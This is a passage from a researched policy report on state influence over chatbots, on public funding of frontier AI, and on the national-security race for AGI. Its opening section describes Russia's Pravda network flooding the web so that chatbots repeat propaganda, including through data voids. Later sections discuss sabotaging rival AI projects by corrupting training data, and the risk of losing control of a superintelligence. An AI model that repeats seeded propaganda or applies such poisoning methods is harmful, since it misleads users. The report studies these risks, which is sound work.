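Russia may already be trying to influence what chatbots say. The Moscow-based Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper, runs about 150 sites that repackage material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. One of its sites has fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Given the network's high output and that site's low traffic, the articles may be meant for AI systems rather than people, a tactic that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls "LLM grooming".

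Researchers disagree about whether it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Other researchers tested four chatbots and found that only 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed.

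The difference probably comes partly from the questions. NewsGuard asked about 15 false stories that the network had spread, so its figure does not measure how often ordinary users encounter Russian propaganda. The researchers with the lower figure blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If a chatbot searches the web for an obscure rumour and finds only Pravda sites, it may repeat them even if none of their text was in its training data. Lawfare argues that some errors arise this way and others from deliberate seeding. A state could best exploit data voids by inventing stories too obscure for anyone to have debunked.

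### The American neutrality rule

In July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets out how agencies must apply it. The models agencies buy must be truthful and must not favour "ideological dogmas". New contracts must include these principles, and an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a breach. The memo exempts national security systems and models acquired under free open-source licences, and expires after two years unless the office extends it.

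A government has to set some requirements for the software its staff use, and it would be negligent to buy a chatbot for its tax office without caring whether the answers were accurate. The memo does not govern how private citizens or companies use AI, whereas China's rules cover services offered to the public. As written, the memo is mostly ordinary procurement policy, but it could become information control if it changed the answers that people outside government get.

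Whether an agency's requirements change the public version of a model depends on how vendors comply. If they can comply by adding an instruction to the government's copy, the public version stays the same. If they have to change the training data or fine-tuning, it may be cheaper to sell the changed model to everyone. A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, makes the second outcome more likely. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the June 2026 version names training-data selection and fine-tuning among the ways ideology could enter a model.

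The same draft would let officials test models without warning, on benchmarks they need not disclose unless they take action against the contractor. A vendor that doesn't know what the test contains has a reason to avoid anything that might annoy the current administration. The March draft gives some idea of what that might be, since it named diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The June draft dropped the example but also removed the reference to "commercial" efforts, so contractors must "ensure" compliance.

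For now, weak checking may limit the rule's effect more than any legal safeguard does. Hickok (2026) criticises the budget office's memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and scrutinising existing contracts only lightly. Publishing the benchmarks would make abuse easier to spot, though vendors could then train their models to pass them.

A European case is closer to the Chinese method. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes an open model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data, and justifies this by citing a Latvian regulator's decisions to block Russian state-controlled sites. Blocking a site is information control, even when a democracy has good reasons for it. The filtering is different because the developers chose to do it and described it publicly, and other companies remain free to train on the text.

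### Open models and many suppliers

These controls may matter less if people can choose another model. Users of an open model can run it without the company's filters and retrain it. People who distrust one supplier can switch to another. The American models in Pan and Xu's study answered nearly every question.

The audits support this only in part. Running DeepSeek's R1 at home avoids the filters on the company's servers, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on its answers. This suggests that the censorship comes from training. Retraining could probably undo some of it, since a few thousand articles were enough to shift Llama 2, but most users will never retrain a model. Companies outside China that build products on Chinese models can unknowingly pass the censorship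 on to their customers.

Having several AI suppliers to choose from helps only people who can reach them. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before it issued its own rules for generative AI. Elsewhere, competition protects users well against refusals, because they can see a refusal and try another model, but less well against a slant that several models have picked up from the same web pages. Waight and colleagues found the same slant in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Chinese speaker who also reads English could notice it by asking the same question in both languages, but someone who reads only Chinese could not make that comparison.

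## What counts as public funding of a frontier system, and how much there is

Public funding of frontier AI is government money that reaches it through purchases, grants, subsidies, loans, shareholdings or state ownership. This definition covers a tax office's chatbot subscription as well as a state laboratory, so a large total does not show that a government is helping to build frontier systems. Governments can also influence a chatbot without paying its developer, by regulating the company or publishing text that ends up in the training data.

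The definition excludes private money, even when politicians announce it. President Trump presented Stargate, a data-centre venture with a planned budget of $500 billion, at the White House in January 2025, but the companies behind it were to raise the money themselves. Tax breaks count as subsidies. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, but these exemptions seldom appear in national totals because they involve no government payment.

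### From renting a model to running a laboratory

The table lists the main forms of public funding, starting with those that do least to build a new frontier system.

| Form | What the money pays for | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buying access | Use of an existing model | Answers for as long as it pays, but no weights |
| Prototype contract | Adapting a model to a government task | A trial version, and any rights the contract grants |
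| Research grant | A team's work on a question or dataset | Findings, trained people and sometimes rights to use inventions |
| Subsidised compute | Part of a developer's bill for chips | A domestic model, which usually belongs to the developer |
| Loan or guarantee | Buildings, power supply and chips | Repayment with interest on a loan, or a fee for a guarantee, if the borrower stays solvent |
| Shareholding | The developer's general budget, if the shares are new | Part of any profits, and perhaps a vote |
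| Government-owned compute | Chips and data centres | Machines that can run any model whose weights it holds |
| State laboratory | Everything, including salaries | The weights |

Suppose a developer needs $1 billion to train its next model, including $600 million for chips. A ministry's $20 million subscription would help only through the profit the developer makes on it. A research grant to a university might produce a better training method, but once published, the method would also help the developer's rivals. A 30% subsidy on the chips would save the developer $180 million. A $1 billion loan would cover the whole cost, but the developer would have to repay it, unlike money the state paid for new shares. A state laboratory would spend the $1 billion itself and keep the model's weights.

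The order is rough, because size matters as well as form. An army that buys a data centre to run a rented chatbot on personnel files adds little to frontier capability, and a much smaller grant to a leading developer could add more. Owning chips is also of limited use without a model to run on them or staff to train one.

State laboratories have already built large models. The Technology Innovation Institute, funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion weights, in 2023. It trained the model on privately owned compute, using up to 4,096 chips in Amazon's cloud. In 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, trained on a publicly owned machine. Neither model matched the best commercial systems of its time.

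### Requests, ceilings and money spent

In the United States, the president requests money, Congress appropriates it, an agency obligates it by signing a contract or grant, and the Treasury pays the bills as they arrive. Headlines often report the requested amount, which Congress may never appropriate.

A contract ceiling is the most an agency may spend under a contract, and the agency can spend far less. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed prototype contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to its announcement of OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. Later orders may have raised that amount, but the ceiling alone doesn't show by how much.

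The table sorts the main American figures by how firm they are. The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, and some titles below use that name.

| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four developers, 2025 | $200 million each | Contract ceilings |
| First commitment under OpenAI's contract | Just under $2 million | Obligated |
| Energy Department awards for the Genesis Mission, 2026 | Up to $5 billion | Announced, as an upper limit |
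| National Science Foundation awards for the Genesis Mission, 2026 | $483 million | Announced |
| Pentagon's share of the Genesis Mission, fiscal 2026 and 2027 | Over $1.5 billion | Planned |
| Pentagon AI infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | Requested |
| Pentagon loan programme, fiscal 2027 | $20 billion | Requested, mostly for other industries |

Pentagon spending on AI is hard to give as a single figure because totals often include drones. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, most of it for uncrewed vehicles. The fiscal 2027 request includes $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy", according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). More than half of this, $53.6 billion, is for a drone programme that includes leased logistics sites and shipping containers. The lines with AI in their titles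 total $48.9 billion, of which $46 billion is for infrastructure.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to science. It began at the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and now involves more than 15 agencies. In July 2026 the administration announced an expansion, with more than $5 billion for the mission (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

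Skinner (2026), writing for SSTI, an organisation that follows research funding, reports that the Energy Department chose 278 projects to share up to $5 billion, an average of at most $18 million each. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four. Companies have a larger role than this suggests, as they make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions.

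The National Science Foundation added $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories and $83 million for centres that organise scientific data. The Pentagon said it was on track to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027. Together with the Energy Department's awards, these sums could exceed $7 billion, so the White House's figure of "more than $5 billion" may leave some of them out. The sums also cover different periods, and most of the Pentagon's money was in a budget that Congress had not yet passed.

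Little of this money is meant to build a frontier system. The White House describes 18 challenges, and none is to train a new general-purpose model. One is to use government supercomputers to train models on hundreds of rare childhood cancers. Others are to predict how the electricity grid behaves, search 150 petabytes of space data, and shorten the design and testing of parts for nuclear weapons. Frontier developers might gain indirectly from better chips or new scientific datasets. But the Genesis Mission mostly funds scientists to use AI, even though the executive order refers to "global technology dominance" in developing it.

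Public funding includes some government-owned compute. The Pentagon's main project of this kind is a high-performance computing system for biosecurity, built with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Skinner reports that the system would receive $30 million in fiscal 2026 and $150 million in fiscal 2027.

### The $46 billion request

The Department of War's request for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" is far larger than its other AI plans. The department now buys separate clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and argues that this is inefficient and unsustainable. It wants a shared system with three levels: a central core for training models, regional computing centres near the military's major headquarters, and small computing units in containers that troops can take with them.

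The attached budget tables divide the money into three lines. The Office of the Secretary of Defense would get $29.5 billion for equipment. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs military networks, would get another $4.2 billion for equipment and $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance.

The largest budget line pays for the Pentagon's AI Arsenal initiative. The initiative would build hardened data centres at several sites, all secure enough for highly classified work, and fill them with a first fleet of GPUs and supercomputers, according to budget documents in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. An official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would support AI across the federal government, not just the Pentagon.

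The request also covers "specific contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", although its name suggests that the state would own everything. Where a contractor owned the machines, the government would be closer to a tenant. The overview does not specify how much of the money would go to these capabilities.

The "training" in the plan could mean building the Pentagon's own frontier model, or much smaller jobs such as adapting a commercial model to classified documents. The machines could make a frontier model possible, but the overview mentions no staff or programme for building a general-purpose model from scratch. This suggests that the Pentagon wants to run and adapt other people's models on its own chips, with the option of doing more later.

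### What Congress did with the request

The administration asked for the entire $46 billion as mandatory spending, outside the regular annual appropriations. It was part of a $350 billion package that Republicans were to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill through the Senate with a simple majority. The package would therefore need nearly all Republican votes but no Democratic ones.

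Members of both parties had doubts about the package. The House's defence policy bill, released in May 2026, left it out, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In a report accompanying their own spending bill, House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for major defence purchases this way (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). President Trump urged Republicans in Congress to pass the package immediately.

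Defense Daily's *House Republicans’ Blueprint For Reconciliation 3.0 Includes $60 Billion For Defense* describes a much smaller alternative. Its $60 billion was slightly less than the administration had requested for the costs of the Iran war, so it left no obvious funding for data centres. In CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*, Senate Republican leader John Thune would not say he had the votes for the full package.

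Republicans lost the midterm elections in November 2026, and Democrats were due to take over Congress in January. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that House Republicans then told Axios the Senate's $350 billion plan had no chance of passing without matching spending cuts. The House had 16 working days left, but Thune still called reconciliation an option.

Regular appropriations were another possible source of funding. The Senate's defence bill, released on 16 November, moved $69 billion from the reconciliation package into the annual budget, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). MeriTalk's list of what the bill would pay for includes drones, missile defence, munitions and satellites, but not the AI data centres.

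The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the method of funding, not to AI. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that one-time money makes it harder for companies to plan and invest, and notes that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. A similar delay would matter a great deal for AI chips, because a newer generation might be on sale by the time the Pentagon signed its orders.

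By early December Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 defence budget. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) describes talks on a package to keep the government open after 11 December, with extra money to replace munitions used in the war. It also quotes Todd Harrison, a defence budget expert, who saw "zero" chance that Congress would approve even the regular part of the administration's defence request.

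A stopgap bill would probably not help the AI request, because such bills mostly continue existing programmes at the previous year's level. The $4.2 billion equipment line received nothing in fiscal 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, so its previous level is zero. As of 3 December 2026, Congress had appropriated none of the $46 billion requested.

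### Loans and shareholdings

The same budget package included a request for $20 billion for the Office of Strategic Capital, the Pentagon's lender to companies. The $20 billion is a loan subsidy, which is the amount the government expects its loans to cost after repayments. If the Pentagon expects to lose $10 on every $100 it lends, a $20 billion subsidy supports $200 billion of loans, which is also the lending limit Congress set in 2025. The actual loss rate would depend on the borrowers.

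Counting either figure as AI funding would be misleading. The Department of War describes loans for industrial capacity, supply chains and critical technologies, so an AI data centre would compete with mines and factories for the money. The department also requested $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund. AI hardware is one item on the fund's long list of possible investments.

In June 2026, President Trump confirmed that officials were considering a plan to give the public a stake in leading AI companies, and said he expected to meet the big developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate shares under the plan, and that the returns could fund a dividend for American households. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take a 50% stake in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said that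 he and Sanders were not very far apart on the economics.

A government stake in a company would count as public funding only if the government bought new shares from the company. Buying shares from an existing investor would pay that investor instead, and a donated share would bring the company no cash. A donation might even make fundraising slightly harder, since existing investors would own a smaller part of the company.

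In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give $2.013 billion in grants to nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM and GlobalFoundries, in exchange for shares. The department's stake in GlobalFoundries was reportedly 1%. These deals show that the government is willing to become a shareholder in technology companies, but quantum computers are not frontier AI systems.

### Programmes in other countries

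Most other governments have no domestic developer as large as the American ones, so they try to make it cheaper to build models at home. The table lists some of the main programmes and the amounts their governments announced. Dollar values are approximate and use exchange rates from around the time of each announcement.

| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China's national AI investment fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Capital its backers promised, not money invested |
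| Shanghai's compute vouchers, 2025 | 600 million yuan ($84 million) | Announced |
| EU AI gigafactories, 2025 | €20 billion ($21 billion) | Target, including private money |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit, 2025 | Up to £500 million ($670 million) | Planned budget |
| South Korea's national model contest, 2025 | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Planned support |
| Japan's chip and AI budget, fiscal 2026 | About ¥1.23 trillion ($7.9 billion) | Requested by the cabinet, mostly for chips |
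| IndiaAI Mission, 2024 | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | Approved by the cabinet |

China uses several forms of public funding at once, through its national, provincial and city governments. One is the compute voucher: a company rents chips from an approved data centre, and the city pays part of the bill. The company keeps the model it trains, and the city gains a local AI firm and a customer for its data centres.

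Chinese cities also buy shares in AI developers. In March 2025 investment companies belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced investments totalling about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) in Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. The cities hoped to attract Zhipu's business as well as earn a return. A shareholding can also give the state some control over a company, and the size of the stake is a poor guide to how much. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats.

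National totals for China are easy to inflate. The national AI fund's backers include a 344-billion-yuan state fund for the chip industry, so adding the two funds together would count some money twice. Private money has also helped produce China's best models. A private hedge fund backed DeepSeek when it built the models that made it famous in early 2025.

The EU plans four or five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, which European companies and researchers could use to train models. Under the European Commission's proposal, the EU budget would pay at most 17% of the capital cost, or €680 million for a €4 billion site. The host countries would pay at least as much as the EU, and private investors would pay most of the rest. The public contribution would therefore be smaller than the €20 billion headline figure.

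Britain's Sovereign AI Unit can invest in domestic companies and help them get compute. Its budget would buy only a fraction of one gigafactory, so the unit is better suited to funding start-ups than to training a frontier model.

South Korea allocates its support through a competition. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, including LG and SK Telecom, to receive chips, data and help with hiring. It planned to eliminate teams at regular reviews and concentrate the support on the winners. India rents GPUs to start-ups and researchers at a subsidised rate, and in 2025 it chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model with 4,096 of these GPUs. Japan pays part of domestic developers' computing costs, but most of its much larger budget goes to semiconductor manufacturing.

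The Gulf states have more money to invest than most of these governments, and have spent much of it abroad. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund has bought shares in Anthropic. This money reaches frontier developers, unlike most of the Genesis Mission's funding. In return, the Gulf states get a financial stake and closer relations with the companies, but not the models' weights. Saudi Arabia has also founded Humain, a state-owned company that builds data centres and Arabic language models.

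### Public and private money compared

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. The table compares each American figure with that total and shows how long the companies would take to invest the same amount at an even pace.

| Public money | Amount | Share of $725 billion | Equivalent company investment |
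|---|---|---|---|
| Four Pentagon contracts, at their ceilings | $0.8 billion | 0.1% | About 10 hours |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion | 0.7% | About 2.5 days |
| AI infrastructure request | $46 billion | 6.3% | About 23 days |

The comparison gives a sense of scale, but the figures measure different things. The $725 billion is planned investment by four companies, the $46 billion is a Pentagon request, and the $0.8 billion is the most the Pentagon could spend under four contracts. The companies' figure covers one year, while the Genesis awards and the contracts can run longer.

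The two totals also cover different kinds of spending. The companies' total includes Amazon's warehouses and the servers behind ordinary search and email, so not all of it is for AI. The Pentagon's request includes $12.3 billion for operation and maintenance, which the companies would not count as investment. Without that, the request is $33.7 billion, or 4.6% of the companies' total. If the Pentagon also obligated only half of the remainder in the first year, as it did with its previous reconciliation money, the first-year amount would be about $17 billion, or 2.3%.

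Public and private figures can also overlap. If the Pentagon pays Microsoft for cloud computing and Microsoft spends that income on data centres, the same money is counted in both figures. The $725 billion leaves out chips that other companies buy directly and the salaries of researchers at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of these corrections reverses the result. Even if only a third of the $725 billion were for AI, that third would be more than five times the full Pentagon request. In the United States, private companies pay for most of the machines that frontier systems run on, and the government is a fairly small customer. In a country with a weaker AI industry, a programme of a few hundred million dollars could pay for most of a domestic model, though probably not one at the frontier.

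### Does buying access pay for the next model?

A developer has only a few ways to fund its next model, and one of them is revenue from its current one. A government that buys a lot of AI may therefore be helping to fund the development of more, depending mainly on what the developer would have done without the order.

Suppose a defence ministry pays $200 million a year to a developer with total revenue of $50 billion. The developer spends $100 million of that on chips and electricity to serve the ministry, and the other $100 million could go towards its next model, which has a budget of $20 billion. The ministry has then covered at most 0.5% of the model's cost, and the developer would almost certainly have built it anyway. The ministry has paid for a service, which hardly counts as public funding of the next frontier system.

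A large purchase could even delay the developer's next model for a while if chips are short, because the chips running the ministry's queries can't be used for training.

The answer changes if the order is large, long-term and hard to cancel. Suppose the ministry promises to buy $2 billion of access every year for ten years, including to models that do not exist yet. The developer can show this contract to a bank, borrow against the future payments and build a data centre that it could not otherwise afford. Although the ministry has only bought access, its promise has helped the developer borrow, much as a loan guarantee would.

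In December 2008, for example, NASA gave SpaceX, then a small company short of cash, a $1.6 billion contract to deliver cargo to the International Space Station. SpaceX had not yet flown the rocket that would carry the cargo. Formally, NASA was buying deliveries, but the contract helped pay for the rocket's development, and Elon Musk has credited NASA with saving the company.

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts resemble the first case much more than the second. Their ceilings were small compared with the cost of frontier AI, the initial commitment to OpenAI was tiny, and the developers had plenty of other customers and investors. The same $200 million could be decisive for a start-up with few customers, such as one building models specifically for the military. A commitment of several billion dollars a year would be harder to classify even for the largest developers, particularly if private investors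 became less willing to fund the next training run.

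## The national-security argument for public funding

American companies already spend far more on frontier AI than their government does, so anyone who wants the government to spend more has to explain what its money would add. The usual explanation is national security. Few advocates set out every step, but the full argument needs five premises:

1. Frontier AI gives a state a large military or intelligence advantage.
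2. If our state does not gain this advantage, a rival will.
3. Private developers will not supply enough of what security needs, such as protection from theft, military versions of their models, and reserve capacity for a crisis.
4. Public money can supply these things.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost and any danger that the spending adds.

The best-known official version of this argument is in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report to Congress. The Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, arguing that whichever country leads in key technologies will shift the balance of power in its favour. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the project's supplies a "DX rating", which obliges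 suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

The Commission proposed no specific investment strategies, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told her that faster permits for data centres might be one way for the government to help. Faster permits would cost taxpayers very little.

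Jeremie and Edouard Harris make a more detailed case in *America's Superintelligence Project*, based on interviews with over 100 specialists. They begin with insiders' accounts of foreign states regularly stealing leading models' weights, and conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. Much of this rests on unnamed sources, so outsiders cannot check it.

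### How large the advantage would be

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage over a rival. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy the rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not face that threat, for instance because its AI could locate every missile submarine and mobile launcher. Nobody has built such weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think automated research could produce them, since even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

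The Commission went further in its 2025 report, claiming that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy", according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). But the main threat to encryption comes from quantum computers, so the claim is weak support for spending on frontier AI.

Armed forces also adopt technology slowly, as the Pentagon's continuing trouble with its supply data shows. If one country gets a new model seven months before its rival but needs 36 months to put it into service, while the rival needs 24, the rival will start using the model five months earlier.

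Advocates can reply that a sufficiently capable AI would speed up its own adoption by cleaning the data and writing the software. The argument is most plausible for cyber operations, where a model can look for flaws in a rival's systems without waiting for new ships or aircraft, and less plausible for operations that depend on munitions factories, trained crews and permission from allies.

A decisive military advantage is harder to get than a smaller one. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states will be able to keep up militarily. For one state to dominate, its AI would have to improve too fast for others to match and also overcome nuclear deterrence. A smaller advantage may still be worth buying, but it justifies less spending and much less risk.

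### Whether a rival would get there

China's frontier AI is generally considered about seven months behind America's, as Yusuf Mahmood told a congressional committee in April 2026. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), published the same month by the House Select Committee on China, reported that China buys many advanced chips legally, smuggles others, and uses large-scale fraud to extract capabilities from American models. The Commission had warned in 2024 that the gap was closing quickly. Two American models led the performance charts that June, but the next five came from Chinese-backed companies, according to InformationWeek's *The New Cold War*.

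This is good evidence that Chinese developers are close behind, but much weaker evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI. The key findings in the Commission's 2024 chapter describe Chinese ambitions for AI in general, alongside batteries, biotechnology and quantum technology, and none of them mentions AGI.

The Harrises point to Chinese infrastructure plans worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power, but say only that these could be seen as the start of a coordinated effort to build superintelligence. The Commission's more recent reasoning is partly secret because in 2025 it put a recommendation on the race in AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

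The small gap between the United States and China supports the claim that a rival will reach the same capabilities, but it also limits what public funding can achieve. If China is only seven months behind, more spending might extend the American lead by a few months, which would matter greatly only if an intelligence explosion could start and finish within those extra months.

Open models narrow the gap further. In a passage quoted by The News in *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories use an open ecosystem to innovate close to the frontier despite limited compute. *Two Loops* also argues that using AI across China's factories generates industrial data, which could give the country an advantage even if export controls limit its training chips. An American project to train a larger model would not remove that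 advantage.

A government that wants sole access to a model could keep its weights secret. The newest closed models may still be well ahead of anything available to download, so a lead is still possible. But open models shorten that lead and make it less useful for ordinary military work, much of which needs a good model rather than the best one.

### What companies leave undone

American developers have so much private investment that they hardly need public money for larger training runs. The case for public funding is stronger for things that commercial customers don't pay for.

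Protection from theft is the clearest example. Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $2 billion in lost business and its country $50 billion in lost military advantage, and that a $5 billion security programme would cut the chance of theft from 50% to 10%. The programme would save the developer an expected $800 million, so the company would not pay for it, but it would save the country an expected $20 billion.

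A former OpenAI researcher described this incentive more bluntly to the Harrises. He said he was only guessing, but he thought the company's leaders knew China could break in and expected no more than a minor penalty from the government, while better security might make them lose the race to AGI.

The example shows that the country should want better security, but taxpayers don't necessarily have to pay for it. A government could require developers to pay instead, as American nuclear power plants pay for their own guards. Such a rule might slow companies that comply, and smaller developers might not be able to afford it. Public money could avoid these problems and speed up the work, which matters because the Harrises think secure data centres take years to prepare.

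The case for funding military versions is weaker, since large developers already compete to supply the Pentagon. The case for funding reserve capacity is stronger, because a company loses money on idle chips and so has little reason to keep thousands of them ready for a war. The government could pay for spare machines, or use something like the DX rating to claim commercial capacity in an emergency. Claiming commercial capacity costs less in peacetime but disrupts other customers when they may also badly need the chips.

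Public money can also support research that takes too long to interest investors. The think tank SCSP (2024) argues that private companies alone "will not be enough" to keep America's technological lead. It wants the government to raise non-defence spending on AI research from about $3 billion a year towards a $32 billion target that a national commission set three years earlier. Most of this money would go to science agencies, and the plan would not require the state to build a frontier system.

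### Whether public money can prevent theft

State control would not guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies got inside even the Manhattan Project, and an AI project would have additional weaknesses. The Harrises warn that American data centres depend on Chinese components and that Taiwan makes most of the chips. Moving this production to the United States would take years.

Staffing is a problem too. Hendrycks and colleagues say Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many others would struggle to get security clearance. Excluding them might reduce spying but could send skilled people to rival laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call security against a superpower "implausible" and would aim instead to stop terrorists and insiders who want to publish the weights. The Harrises see the same workforce as a serious vulnerability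 but still want a heavily secured project.

Imperfect security can be worth paying for. Making a theft take a year instead of a week gives the defender more time, and a thief still needs chips and skilled staff to use stolen weights. But guarding the weights does not stop a rival from posing as an ordinary customer, collecting a model's answers and training another model on them.

The order of spending also matters. The Harrises fear that an American laboratory will come close to superintelligence and that China will then copy its work, sabotage it, and hand the stolen technology to Chinese companies. Until the laboratories are secure, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose". If they are right, a larger training budget could help China more than the United States, so security should be funded first.

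### A mathematical model of the race

Even if public money worked as intended, it could make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this possibility with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins.

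The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. A victory is worth *s*, because a rival's success is worth nothing to the team, so the expected gain is ε × *s*. The team already had a 1/2 chance of winning, and in those cases it now faces an extra risk of ε, so the expected loss is ε/2.

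The gain and loss balance when *s* = 1/2. Both teams choose that safety level, and neither can do better by changing only its own level. The chance of disaster is 50%. The table uses the same study's formulas for this and other cases, all with μ = 1.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
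| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information about capabilities increases the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut safety precautions. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk in every case, while adding teams usually raises it.

Public funding could raise or lower the risk. Suppose two governments merge five companies into two national projects. If teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', the risk depends only on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 therefore face the same 50% risk as two national projects with an enmity of 1. The mergers would reduce the risk only if they raised enmity by a factor of less than 2.5.

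These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that one team wins everything and that each unit of safety reduces speed by exactly one unit. In practice, work that makes AI more reliable can also make it more useful. Teams in the model also cannot steal from or attack one another, or sign a treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a state is close to superintelligence, its rivals will speed up their own work and also try to disable the state's project before it finishes. The rivals have reason to do so because the state might either lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate them. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

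A rival would probably start with espionage. It could then sabotage the project secretly, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with cyberattacks and then perhaps with missiles. If it escalated further, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

On this view, the Commission's Manhattan Project would invite an attack. Satellites could easily find its huge data centre, and hypersonic missiles could destroy it. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and insiders would still be a threat.

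Hendrycks and colleagues still see a role for the state. They want more chip factories and drones at home, better tracking of advanced chips, and cyberweapons for use against dangerous AI projects. These measures are compatible with public funding, but not with a government bid for sole control of superintelligence.

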